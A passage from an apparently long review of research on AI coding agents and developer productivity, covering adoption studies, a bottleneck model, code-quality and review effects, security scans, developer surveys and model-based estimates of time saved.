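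Counting issues would miss some of the gain if the issues had become bigger, which could have happened. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. They also found no significant rise in epics, Jira's name for whole projects or features. Engineers may still have used AI for small improvements that nobody recorded as an issue.

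Code reviews provide the most direct evidence of a bottleneck in Chen and Stratton's study. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton thus observed a delay at one of the later stages, while Demirer and colleagues could only infer from the shrinking gains that people were holding those stages up. Reviews may have taken longer because reviewers had too much code to read or because the code needed more correction. The higher share of revisions suggests that the amount of code wasn't the only problem.

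The study found no clear effect on jobs. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment after they adopted agents, but for engineers it rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. This uncertainty also affects the result on output, because a firm that resolved the same number of issues with 10% fewer engineers would be resolving 11% more per engineer, and the data can't exclude a fall of that size.

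### Why the estimates of extra code are so far apart

Both studies found smaller gains in finished software than in code, but their estimates of the extra code differ widely. One found that interactive agents raised commits by 109%, while the other found that agents raised them by 20%. Pull requests are a little easier to compare because more studies have counted them.

| Study | Who adopted agents | Change in pull requests |
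|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Individuals on public GitHub | +65% |
| Sarkar | Organisations that already used Cursor | +39% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Engineers at Microsoft | +24% |
| Chen and Stratton | Whole firms | +23% |

Chen and Stratton think their estimates are low mainly because they record when each firm adopted an agent, rather than when each engineer started using it. When a firm buys an agent, some engineers use it all day and others ignore it. If engineers who write 40% of the firm's code use the agent and each produces 50% more, the firm's output rises by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, include only people known to have used the tool.

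Those people also chose to use it and left public evidence that they did. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 199% among Claude Code users and by 43% among users of Copilot's interactive agent. They suggest that Claude Code may have attracted more sophisticated programmers, who would benefit more from any tool. Pull requests rose by 21% among users of Copilot's agent, almost the same as Chen and Stratton's figure for firms.

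The studies also differ in how they average. Demirer and colleagues calculate a percentage change for every developer and take the mean, so someone who makes one commit a week counts as much as someone who makes a hundred. In their example, one developer goes from 1 commit to 2, a rise of 100%, and another goes from 100 to 110, a rise of 10%. The average rise is 55%, but the two together produce only about 11% more commits.

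For interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting each group by its commits lowers the overall rise from 109% to roughly 70%. The lower number is more relevant to employers because full-time engineers resemble the most active group more than the least active one.

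A large gap remains even after that adjustment. Part of it may reflect the difference between public and private work. An agent may lead a developer to start a weekend project and publish it on GitHub without much changing her work for her employer.

Suproteem Sarkar's study of Cursor's agent compared organisations that had already been using Cursor before the agent came out with others that had not. According to Sneider's *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies* (2026), the comparison covered 15 weeks and used data from Cursor itself. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that organisations that used the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in the share of merged code that developers soon reversed and relatively fewer bug fixes.

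The wider study covered tens of thousands of developers, but the 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations with eight others. If a reorganisation or a big launch changed the output of two of those eight, the estimate could change a lot, however many developers each one employed. Organisations that chose Cursor early may also have been growing faster, although a difference in growth before the agent came out would have been some sign of this.

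### Measuring how much AI a developer uses

All these studies treat adoption as either present or absent. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, instead estimated how much of each developer's code AI had written. *Science* published a later version in 2026.

To tell AI-written code from human code, they trained a classifier on pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. The human examples were mainly Python functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed. To create the AI versions, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. On examples it had not seen, the classifier gave an AI-written function a higher score than a human one about 96% of the time.

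Daniotti and colleagues analyzed public Python code by 200,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 30% of new functions by developers in the United States at the end of 2024, compared with 24% in Germany, 22% in India and 12% in China. People who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced developers used it for 28%.

The researchers compared each developer's output in quarters when she used more or less AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Even when AI was supposedly writing 30% of her code, a developer made only about 2.4% more commits than when she used none, far less than the 36% increase that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete.

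The 2.4% estimate is probably too low. When a classifier mislabels some functions, it adds random error to a developer's measured AI use, which hides some of the real connection with her output. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they did not design the study mainly to identify cause and effect. A developer might also use more AI in a quarter when she has little time for programming, which would make AI look less helpful than it is. Even so, the result is a warning that AI can write a large share of a developer's code without increasing her output much, because she would have written most of that code herself.

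The study also found that at 30% AI use, developers adopted 2.2% more libraries that were new to their work and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries, which suggests that they were experimenting more. This adds to the value of their work even if the number of commits stays the same.

Daniotti and colleagues calculated the dollar value of the 2.4% increase in commits by multiplying it by the $400 billion to $600 billion that they estimate American employers spend each year on wages for programming. The result is $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year. The calculation assumes that 2.4% more commits are worth 2.4% more in wages, and every study that looks beyond commits gives reason to doubt that.

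### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. For example, developers turn lines into files and pull requests into finished features. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If it is well above 1, plenty of code can compensate for a lack of reviewers, but if it is close to zero, extra code is of little use without more reviewers.

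The researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.25, the value that best reproduced the shrinkage they had found for autocomplete. A simple version of the model for a single stage shows what such a low number means. Let A be the amount of code that reaches the stage and H the human effort available there, both equal to 1 before AI. If the two have equal shares in producing the output, then:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

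The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The equal shares are assumed here to keep the example simple.

| Code (A) | Human effort (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.31 |

Tripling the amount of code raises output by about 24%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling. Once there is plenty of code, human effort matters far more than additional code. Doubling human effort raises output from 1.24 to 2.31 times its original level, while cutting human effort by 10% halves the gain from AI.

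Demirer and colleagues estimate a larger share for the earlier stage's output, 0.75 instead of 0.5, which limits the gain at a single stage to 59%. Code has to pass through five such stages to become a release, and applying the formula five times limits the gain in releases to about 9%, however much code the tool produces. The measured increase in releases was 10% with autocomplete and 20% with interactive agents, so if the model is right, agents must do more than supply extra code. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the earlier stages, where agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicted.

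They describe the model as highly stylised, and its exact numbers deserve little weight. They chose two values to fit five results and assumed that the same two applied at every stage. The model also holds human effort fixed. In practice, a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which corresponds to raising H in the table. How long the bottleneck will last depends largely on whether developers do so.

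### Whether the bottleneck will last

Research on other technologies gives some reason to expect that firms will adjust. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers that used AI in production and found a J-curve, in which performance fell at first and improved later. Older businesses suffered most of the early losses. These firms were installing AI in factories, often along with robots, so their experience may not apply to a coding agent that takes minutes to install.

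Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a gap between the productivity gains firms perceived and those visible in their results. They think delayed revenue probably explains the gap. They also found that most firms' use of AI was shallow, consisting mainly of subscriptions. Firms that only buy subscriptions may avoid the manufacturers' early losses, but may also miss the later gains if those depend on reorganising the work.

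Software firms can adjust by assigning more people to review, letting small changes through with lighter checks, or hiring people to test products and talk to customers. Jellyfish suggests that some engineers have already put the time they save into testing and more thorough reviews, and that many firms still don't use AI on their most important projects. If so, part of the missing output is the result of deliberate choices, and it may appear as firms grow more confident.

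However, a 2025 Harvard working paper described in Scientific American indicated that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less time reviewing contributions and managing projects. That is an understandable choice for people who enjoy programming, but it takes effort away from review, which already gets too little.

There is little sign so far that developers get more out of agents simply by having them for longer. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their extra commits levelled off for several months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Better models also seem to change what people attempt. In a later study with Cursor, Sarkar found that developers at 500 companies used AI more as models improved (summarised in Melas-Kyriazi, *Better AI models enable more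 ambitious work*). Demirer and colleagues cite a 44% rise in weekly messages to Cursor's agent after the releases of late 2025, mostly for more complex tasks.

Improved tools might remove the bottleneck without much adjustment by firms, if agents become able to review code and manage releases as well as write code. Demirer and colleagues think the gap may narrow in this way, and Eastwood reports the same expectation in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Demirer and colleagues' figures support this for pull requests. In percentage terms, pull requests rose about a third as much as commits with autocomplete, and 60% as much with interactive agents. For releases, however, the proportion fell from 28% to 19%. The bottleneck seems to have moved to a later stage, though the estimates for releases are too uncertain to be sure.

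Agents have not been in wide use long enough to settle the question. The first ones became popular in early 2025, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so most firms had used agents for a year at most. If adjustment is the explanation, resolved issues should start to catch up with pull requests at the firms that adopted first, even without a new model. But resolved issues could also fall further behind. Sneider describes a study of open-source projects in which the extra output from Cursor faded after two months while the code stayed more complex than before. More complex code would make every later change slower to write and review.

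## What repositories show about code quality and review

The adoption studies measured how much developers produced, but code also takes work later, when someone has to fix or extend it. A repository keeps past versions of its code, so researchers can run the same automatic checks on each month's version. They can then compare projects that adopted an assistant with similar projects that did not.

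### What the measures count

In these studies, "quality" mostly means something that a program can count across hundreds of projects.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness as a sign of later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious or untidy code that a checking program finds without running it | Mixes bugs with matters of style and includes false alarms |
| Cognitive complexity | Conditions and loops, with extra points for nesting | Grows with the size of the project |
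| Duplication | The share of lines that repeat other lines | Some repetition is harmless |
| Reverts | Merged changes that developers later undo | Misses faults that nobody notices or that someone repairs in another way |
| Security flaws | Known types of weakness that a scanner recognises | Misses unfamiliar flaws and counts many that no attacker could use |

Most of the studies below take their warnings and complexity scores from SonarQube, a program that checks code. It adds one point to the complexity score for each condition or loop, plus another for every level of nesting around it. Three conditions in a row score 3, while three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because anyone reading the innermost one has to keep the other two in mind. A project's complexity is the total for all its code.

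The warnings are mostly about tidiness. He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, sorted a sample of about 195,000 warnings from projects that had adopted Cursor. New warnings about names that break a language's conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, while those about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7. Warnings about outdated functions fell from 18 to 13. A large rise in warnings therefore need not mean a large rise in bugs, though without a comparison group the sample can't show whether Cursor caused these changes.

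Complexity is plausibly a better predictor of later maintenance effort, since people have to understand code before they can change it. But complexity measures were designed for human-written code, and developers in the "Echoes of AI" experiment did not clearly take longer to extend AI-assisted code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

He et al. searched GitHub for projects with a Cursor configuration file, which holds a team's standing instructions for the assistant, and treated the date the file first appeared as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

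To find comparable projects, the researchers estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on the project's age and its monthly activity over the previous six months. They matched each adopter with three projects with a similar likelihood and the same main language but no Cursor file. Some projects matched several adopters, so the comparison group had 1,380 projects. The researchers then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

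In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. In the second month, commits were still 14.5% higher. After that, there was no significant gain in either measure. The effects on quality lasted longer. Over all the months after adoption, warnings averaged 30% higher than expected and complexity 42% higher. Duplication did not clearly change.

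A configuration file shows that somebody set Cursor up, but not how much the team used it. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the file also made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more plausible that Cursor was responsible. Many developers in both groups were probably using other AI tools, so the estimates compare Cursor with the ordinary practice of the time and provide little evidence about working without AI.

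### How much complexity slows later work

The researchers also estimated whether worse code slows a project down. The effect also runs the other way, because a busy month usually makes a project more complex. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues took the part of each month's complexity that earlier months predict and related it to the lines added in the following month.

The paper's text puts the drag at 64.5% fewer lines added for each doubling of complexity. That doesn't match the coefficient it reports, which is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale and implies a smaller effect:

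2^(−0.718) − 1 ≈ −39%

On the same scale, the 42% rise in complexity that followed adoption would reduce later output by about 22%. That reduction is substantial but too small to explain why the early gain disappeared. By the same model's estimate, Cursor raised lines added to about 2.8 times their usual level, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain.

He and colleagues therefore suspect that many developers tried Cursor, grew frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when someone edited the Cursor file, which fits this explanation, but people may also be more likely to edit the file when they are busy with the project. If abandonment is the main reason, the fading gain is better evidence about Cursor as it was in early 2025 than about how much complex code slows developers in the long run.

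### More code or worse code

A project with more features needs more code, and more code contains more conditions and loops, so total complexity would rise after adoption even if every new line were as clear as the old ones. He and colleagues tested this defence of the assistants with a second model that compared projects whose size and output were changing in similar ways.

In this comparison, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so the extra warnings seem to come mainly from having more code. Complexity was still 9% higher, which the researchers regard as strong evidence that code written with Cursor was inherently more complex.

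The 42% and 9% estimates aren't directly comparable, so the 33-point difference can't simply be attributed to growth. The model behind the 42% had already adjusted for lines of code. The second model also adjusts for complexity in the previous month, so it treats any effect that has already built up as part of the project's history, and the lasting effect could be larger than 9%.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of features. If a developer would write a feature in 100 lines and an agent takes 200, adjusting for size treats the extra 100 lines as growth, even though they add nothing for users. The test shows whether complexity rose faster than the amount of code. Testing whether it rose faster than the software's functionality would require measuring the features themselves.

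A more serious doubt concerns the main result, which is a difference-in-differences estimate. There are several ways to calculate one when projects adopt an assistant at different times, and the paper's appendix compares three.

| Method | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | +30% | +42% |
| Older standard method | +18% | +26% |
| Separate estimate for each month's adopters | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

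The last method estimates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted in the same month, then averages the results. He and colleagues point out that many of these groups had fewer than 100 projects, which makes the estimates imprecise. But the 95% interval for complexity runs from about −23% to +20%, so imprecision alone doesn't explain the difference from a rise of 42%. The methods also adjust differently for changes after adoption, and the researchers say they can't determine which is right. Their finding that output rose briefly is better supported, because all three methods show it.

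Counting flaws per line of code adjusts for a project's size, but it can also mislead, because the rate falls if the code grows and the number of flaws stays the same. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents with 77 that had not. They counted architectural flaws, such as two parts of a program that depend on each other, so that nobody can change one without considering both. Over six months, the adopters' code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, while the number of flaws barely changed (+1.1%, with an interval from −8% to +11%). Flaws per thousand lines therefore fell by an estimated 6.7%.

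Developers had just as many architectural flaws to deal with as before, so the drop in flaws relative to the amount of code was not an improvement in architecture. The result is still mildly reassuring, because the extra code did not bring a matching increase in flaws. It is compatible with the Cursor study if agents write tangled functions but mostly preserve the boundaries between the parts of a program, an explanation that Larsen and Moghaddam suggest but did not test.

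### Projects that already had an AI editor

Agarwal and colleagues applied the main method of the Cursor study to autonomous agents. Most adoptions took place between April and July 2025. They separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 projects that already showed signs of an AI editor, and matched those 117 with 73 others.

| Change after adopting an agent | Agent came first | AI editor came first |
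|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Comments as a share of lines | +4% (not significant) | +22% |

Projects that already had an AI editor gained almost no output from agents. The editor may already have provided the easiest gains. But these projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars compared with 68, and established projects may be slower to merge an agent's work. The study can't separate the two explanations.

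Complexity rose in these projects even though they were not adding more lines of code, which suggests new features don't explain the rise. However, their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge such early differences as a limitation. They also report results from only one method, so their study doesn't resolve the disagreement between methods in the Cursor study.

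The study's selection criteria may inflate the gains in output. Each adopting project needed at least ten pull requests from agents, which excludes teams that tried an agent once and gave up, as well as projects that became inactive soon after adoption. The comparison projects did not have to meet a similar requirement to stay active.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, used the same data to examine whether files of written instructions for the AI make a difference. Such a file might tell an agent to follow the team's naming rules or run certain checks before finishing. Among projects where an agent came first, complexity rose by 53% in those without instruction files and by 27% in those with them.

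The evidence that writing an instruction file helps is weak, though it takes little effort. Teams that write instructions may also review more carefully, and some may have added the file only after adopting the agent. Judging by the standard errors, chance could also produce the gap between 53% and 27%. Researchers in the Cursor study identified adopters by their configuration files, so every adopter had one, and the main estimate was still a 42% rise in complexity.

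### Whether agents make reviewers less careful

Code review is supposed to catch what automatic checks miss, but reviewers who see one acceptable change after another from an agent might start to approve changes without much thought. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

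Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, and their reviews changed in similar ways. Awan concludes that the lighter reviews probably reflect a wider trend. Without this comparison group, the before-and-after change would look like good evidence that agents make reviewers complacent.

Some differences remained after accounting for the comparison group. Descriptions of pull requests became 77% longer in the repositories with agents, and all three measures of testing improved somewhat. Awan takes this as a sign that developers put more effort into documentation and testing, but agents can also write descriptions and tests, so these changes don't prove that anyone worked harder. Developers in the comparison group may also have used AI in ways that left no public trace, in which case AI could have contributed to the trend in both groups.

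Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, reached a more worrying conclusion from the same public collection of agents' pull requests. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

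Yu and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with human ones in the same repositories. Approval of human pull requests fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, while approval of agents' work rose, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards everyone. But the comparison covered only approvals. The fall in comments has no control group, and Awan's results suggest that it might have happened anyway. The agents also improved during 2025, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure how good the changes were, so it can't show whether reviewers became complacent or had good reason to trust the agents.

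*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. This practice varied a great deal between repositories, so an average for agents partly reflects which projects use them.

### Busy reviewers and a flat rate of reverts

Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. A firm may respond to such delays by relying less on human reviewers and more on AI tools. He and colleagues studied the company that set out to double its merged pull requests and found that the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19%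 to 84%.

The rate of reverts stayed flat as scrutiny fell. If less scrutiny had let through many serious faults, developers would probably have had to undo more changes, so the flat rate is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence against slow deterioration, because developers have no reason to revert a confusing design that works today, and a team that finds a bug may fix it instead of undoing the whole change.

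The revert rate can also fall while the amount of repair work grows. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts became a smaller share of the total. He and colleagues had no records of the faults and outages that customers experienced.

### Security

A single security flaw can do more harm than thousands of badly chosen names. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) recounts an early experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Another early user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, had partly conflicting results, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). Both studies tested tools that are now outdated, but overconfidence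 would matter even more today if fewer people besides the author read the code.

More recently, Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that were attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest rate of flaws, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). This shows that flawed AI-written code gets published, but to tell whether AI made the code less secure, we would need to know how often comparable human-written files have the same weaknesses. The rate would also rise if agents wrote longer files, because a longer file has more places for a flaw.

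In the Cursor study's sample of warnings, new security problems rose from 1.8 to 3.8 per project per month after projects adopted Cursor, but the study had no comparison group for this figure. Some of the increase may come from the extra code that developers wrote just after adopting Cursor, and static analysis can't show how many of the problems an attacker could have exploited.

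## What developers and AI companies report about their own gains

Automatic checks can count what ends up in a repository, but they can't show what the work was worth or whether the developer would have done it without an assistant. Surveys let developers report both, cost little to run, and cover work that leaves no public trace. But to say how much AI helps, respondents have to imagine the same month without it. People are bad at this. Even the developers in METR's first experiment, who had just worked both with and without AI, mistook a slowdown for a gain.

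### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and contacts. METR paid about 70% of respondents, $200 each on average. Respondents had an average of 12 years of programming experience but only seven months with agents, and half regularly used Claude Code.

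With a response rate of 2%, the sample could easily be unrepresentative. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than most, or have unusual views on it.

METR asked about speed and value separately. The speed question was about how much longer the respondent's tasks would have taken without AI. Value meant whatever she, her team or her leadership would find valuable, and METR asked about it in three ways:

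- How many months would she have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of her, with the same skills but no AI, would her team have to hire to replace her?
- What fraction of the value would she have produced without AI?

The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

Part of that range comes from the wording. METR designed the third question to get answers consistent with those to the first. Someone who said she would have needed two months should also say she would have produced half the value. But the answers to the two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that many respondents had no firm figure in mind.

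METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median estimate of the gain was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. The 2025 figure is close to the mistaken estimates in METR's first experiment that spring, but the survey covered different people doing different work, so some of them may really have gained.

### Why speed gain can exceed value gain

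METR expected the speed figure to be higher, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends 36 of them on her usual work, which would have taken 54 hours by hand. In the other four hours, she has an agent build an interactive dashboard for the team's data. Building it by hand would have taken 66 hours, so she would never have started. The dashboard is nice to have, but her team would value it no more than six hours of her usual work done by hand.

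| | Hours with AI | Hours the same tasks would take by hand | Value, in hours of usual work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 36 | 54 | 54 |
| Dashboard | 4 | 66 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 60 |

Her tasks took 40 hours with AI and would have taken 120 without it, so she can truthfully report a speed gain of 3 times. In those 40 hours she produced as much value as 60 hours of the usual work she would have done without AI, so her value gain is 1.5 times.

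If she had skipped the dashboard and done four more hours of usual work with AI, the value would still have been 60, because AI makes her usual work 1.5 times as fast. Her speed gain would have been 1.5 times, half the figure with the dashboard.

Value can also rise by more than speed if an assistant lets a developer attempt a task far more valuable than her usual work. METR's medians suggest that low-value extra tasks are more common, and METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not wider.

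### Checking the extreme answers

METR gave respondents points for inconsistent or implausible answers, such as claiming more experience with agents than with language-model tools in general, or saying in one answer that AI raised the value of their work and in another that it lowered it. It removed the 10 of the original 359 respondents who had more than five points, leaving 349. Only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time. A stricter or looser cutoff made little difference to most of the main results, though the median for speed was more sensitive.

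METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge. METR could not confirm any of the seven reports, which isn't encouraging, though seven extreme answers hardly affect a median.

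METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They know about the first experiment, which may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious. Alternatively, their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the view that their answers were more accurate.

The survey also tried to measure the value of AI tools in money. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month, which seems consistent with a large gain. METR considers this weak evidence because it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate respondents' salaries from their employer and location, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for a tool that mostly benefits their employer. METR suggests a stricter test in which some respondents would actually lose access for a month.

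### Satisfied developers who save less than an hour

Developers at BNY Mellon reported much more modest gains. According to Chen and colleagues, about 8,000 of the bank's engineers completed a wider survey, and 2,989 of them, a majority of the engineers with access to GitHub Copilot, chose to answer at least one of two questions about it. One question asked about satisfaction, and 86% were satisfied or very satisfied. The other asked about time saved in an average week, and about 60% reported less than an hour.

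In a 40-hour week, one hour is 2.5%. The results of the two surveys differ so much partly because they covered different people and different tools. METR's respondents included many heavy users of agents, while the bank asked its ordinary engineers about one product. The bank's result was also low compared with similar companies, according to DX, the firm whose survey platform the bank used. Some engineers said that Copilot repeated the same wrong answer when asked to fix a mistake, or that it handled the language C# badly.

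The form of the question also affects the answers. METR asked for a multiple, which can be any size, while the bank offered five options, from "no time savings" to more than two hours a week. An engineer who saves two and a half hours a week therefore gives the bank the same answer as one who saves 15. The bank's scale also has no option for losing time, so engineers who are slowed down by Copilot have to choose the same answer as those it doesn't affect.

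Engineers' satisfaction did not always match the time they saved. Many were very satisfied with a tiny saving, but more than 100 others were neutral or dissatisfied despite reporting that they saved over two hours a week. A company that asked only about satisfaction would not have identified this second group, who may have had good reasons for disliking a tool that saved them time.

By 2025, 84% of professional developers had adopted AI coding assistants or wanted to, according to a survey that Wittig and colleagues cite. That figure combines daily users with people who had not yet started, so it doesn't show how much anyone gained.

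### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

Since people are unreliable judges of their unaided time, some researchers have asked language models instead. Amy Deng of METR tried this on 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, she calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

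To estimate how long the work took with AI, she divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several agents were running. To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, one model condensed each transcript, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the background would need to produce the successful parts of the result. GPT-5 was told to leave out failed and abandoned work, the effort of setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

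The factor ranged from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made each person, because people use an agent where they expect it to help, and the transcripts therefore leave out the work it doesn't speed up. In Deng's example, a researcher codes for four hours with a factor of 4 and spends another four in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, 2.5 times the eight hours she worked.

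Extra tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick also inflate the factor. Deng had one colleague go through eight pull requests. The colleague would not have done about three and a half of them without AI, and those made up around 47% of the estimated unaided time.

Her method for measuring time with AI probably raises the factor further. Half an hour spent reading an agent's changes without typing counts as no time, although reading is a large part of the job.

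Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones, most by staff looking at their own transcripts. The two sets put the tasks in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but the model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three and usually too high. When several colleagues estimated their own speed-up for a few days, all their estimates were lower than the model's. The colleagues weren't necessarily right, but using a model instead of memory doesn't reliably remove exaggeration.

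The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. This fits Domenic Denicola's hopes for running agents in parallel, but the evidence comes from one person, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to public code. It studied 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three models estimate how long each merged pull request would take one engineer without AI. It used the middle estimate and divided those hours among the days the contributor made commits. A pull request estimated at 30 hours, with commits on three days, would add 10 hours to each day.

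| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column is the most striking, because no engineer could do 24 hours of work in a day by hand. Epoch AI's summary compares 8% in the latest quarter with 2% a year earlier, but that 2% represents only two days. The rise since late 2025 is larger and based on far more data.

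The number of days that pass the 24-hour mark depends a good deal on which model makes the estimates. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day that one model puts at 24 hours of work could be ten hours by another's estimate. If the models overestimated equally throughout, that would not produce a rise, but a drift towards longer code could if they mistake length for difficulty. Epoch AI instructed them not to, but METR's check against human estimates doesn't apply directly, because Epoch AI's models were given the finished changes and not the transcripts. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper limit on time saved, since without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

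### Staff polls at Anthropic

AI companies have the most experience with coding agents and can survey their own staff, but their published surveys provide limited evidence. According to METR, the staff surveys in Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 participants. For the later Mythos model, Anthropic polled 130 people on its internal Slack. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey in it was of little use as evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

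The reported gains have become very large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls in October 2026, said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A poll about speed invites the same answer as the dashboard example.

Outsiders had already questioned a smaller claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues for surveying employees who understand exactly what each kind of gain means and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they do not represent the whole staff. METR would prefer to ask managers or productivity researchers how much value their colleagues gain. Either group should understand the question better than someone who happens to see it on Slack. However,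 people who follow AI forecasting closely may already have firm beliefs about the answer.

Anthropic has published a count as well as opinions. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself*, adding that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated what the figure could mean for a researcher's total output, using a standard formula from economics:

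gain in output = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If coding took half of a researcher's time, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The other economic models METR tried also gave gains of more than 2 times, assuming no gain on anything except code.

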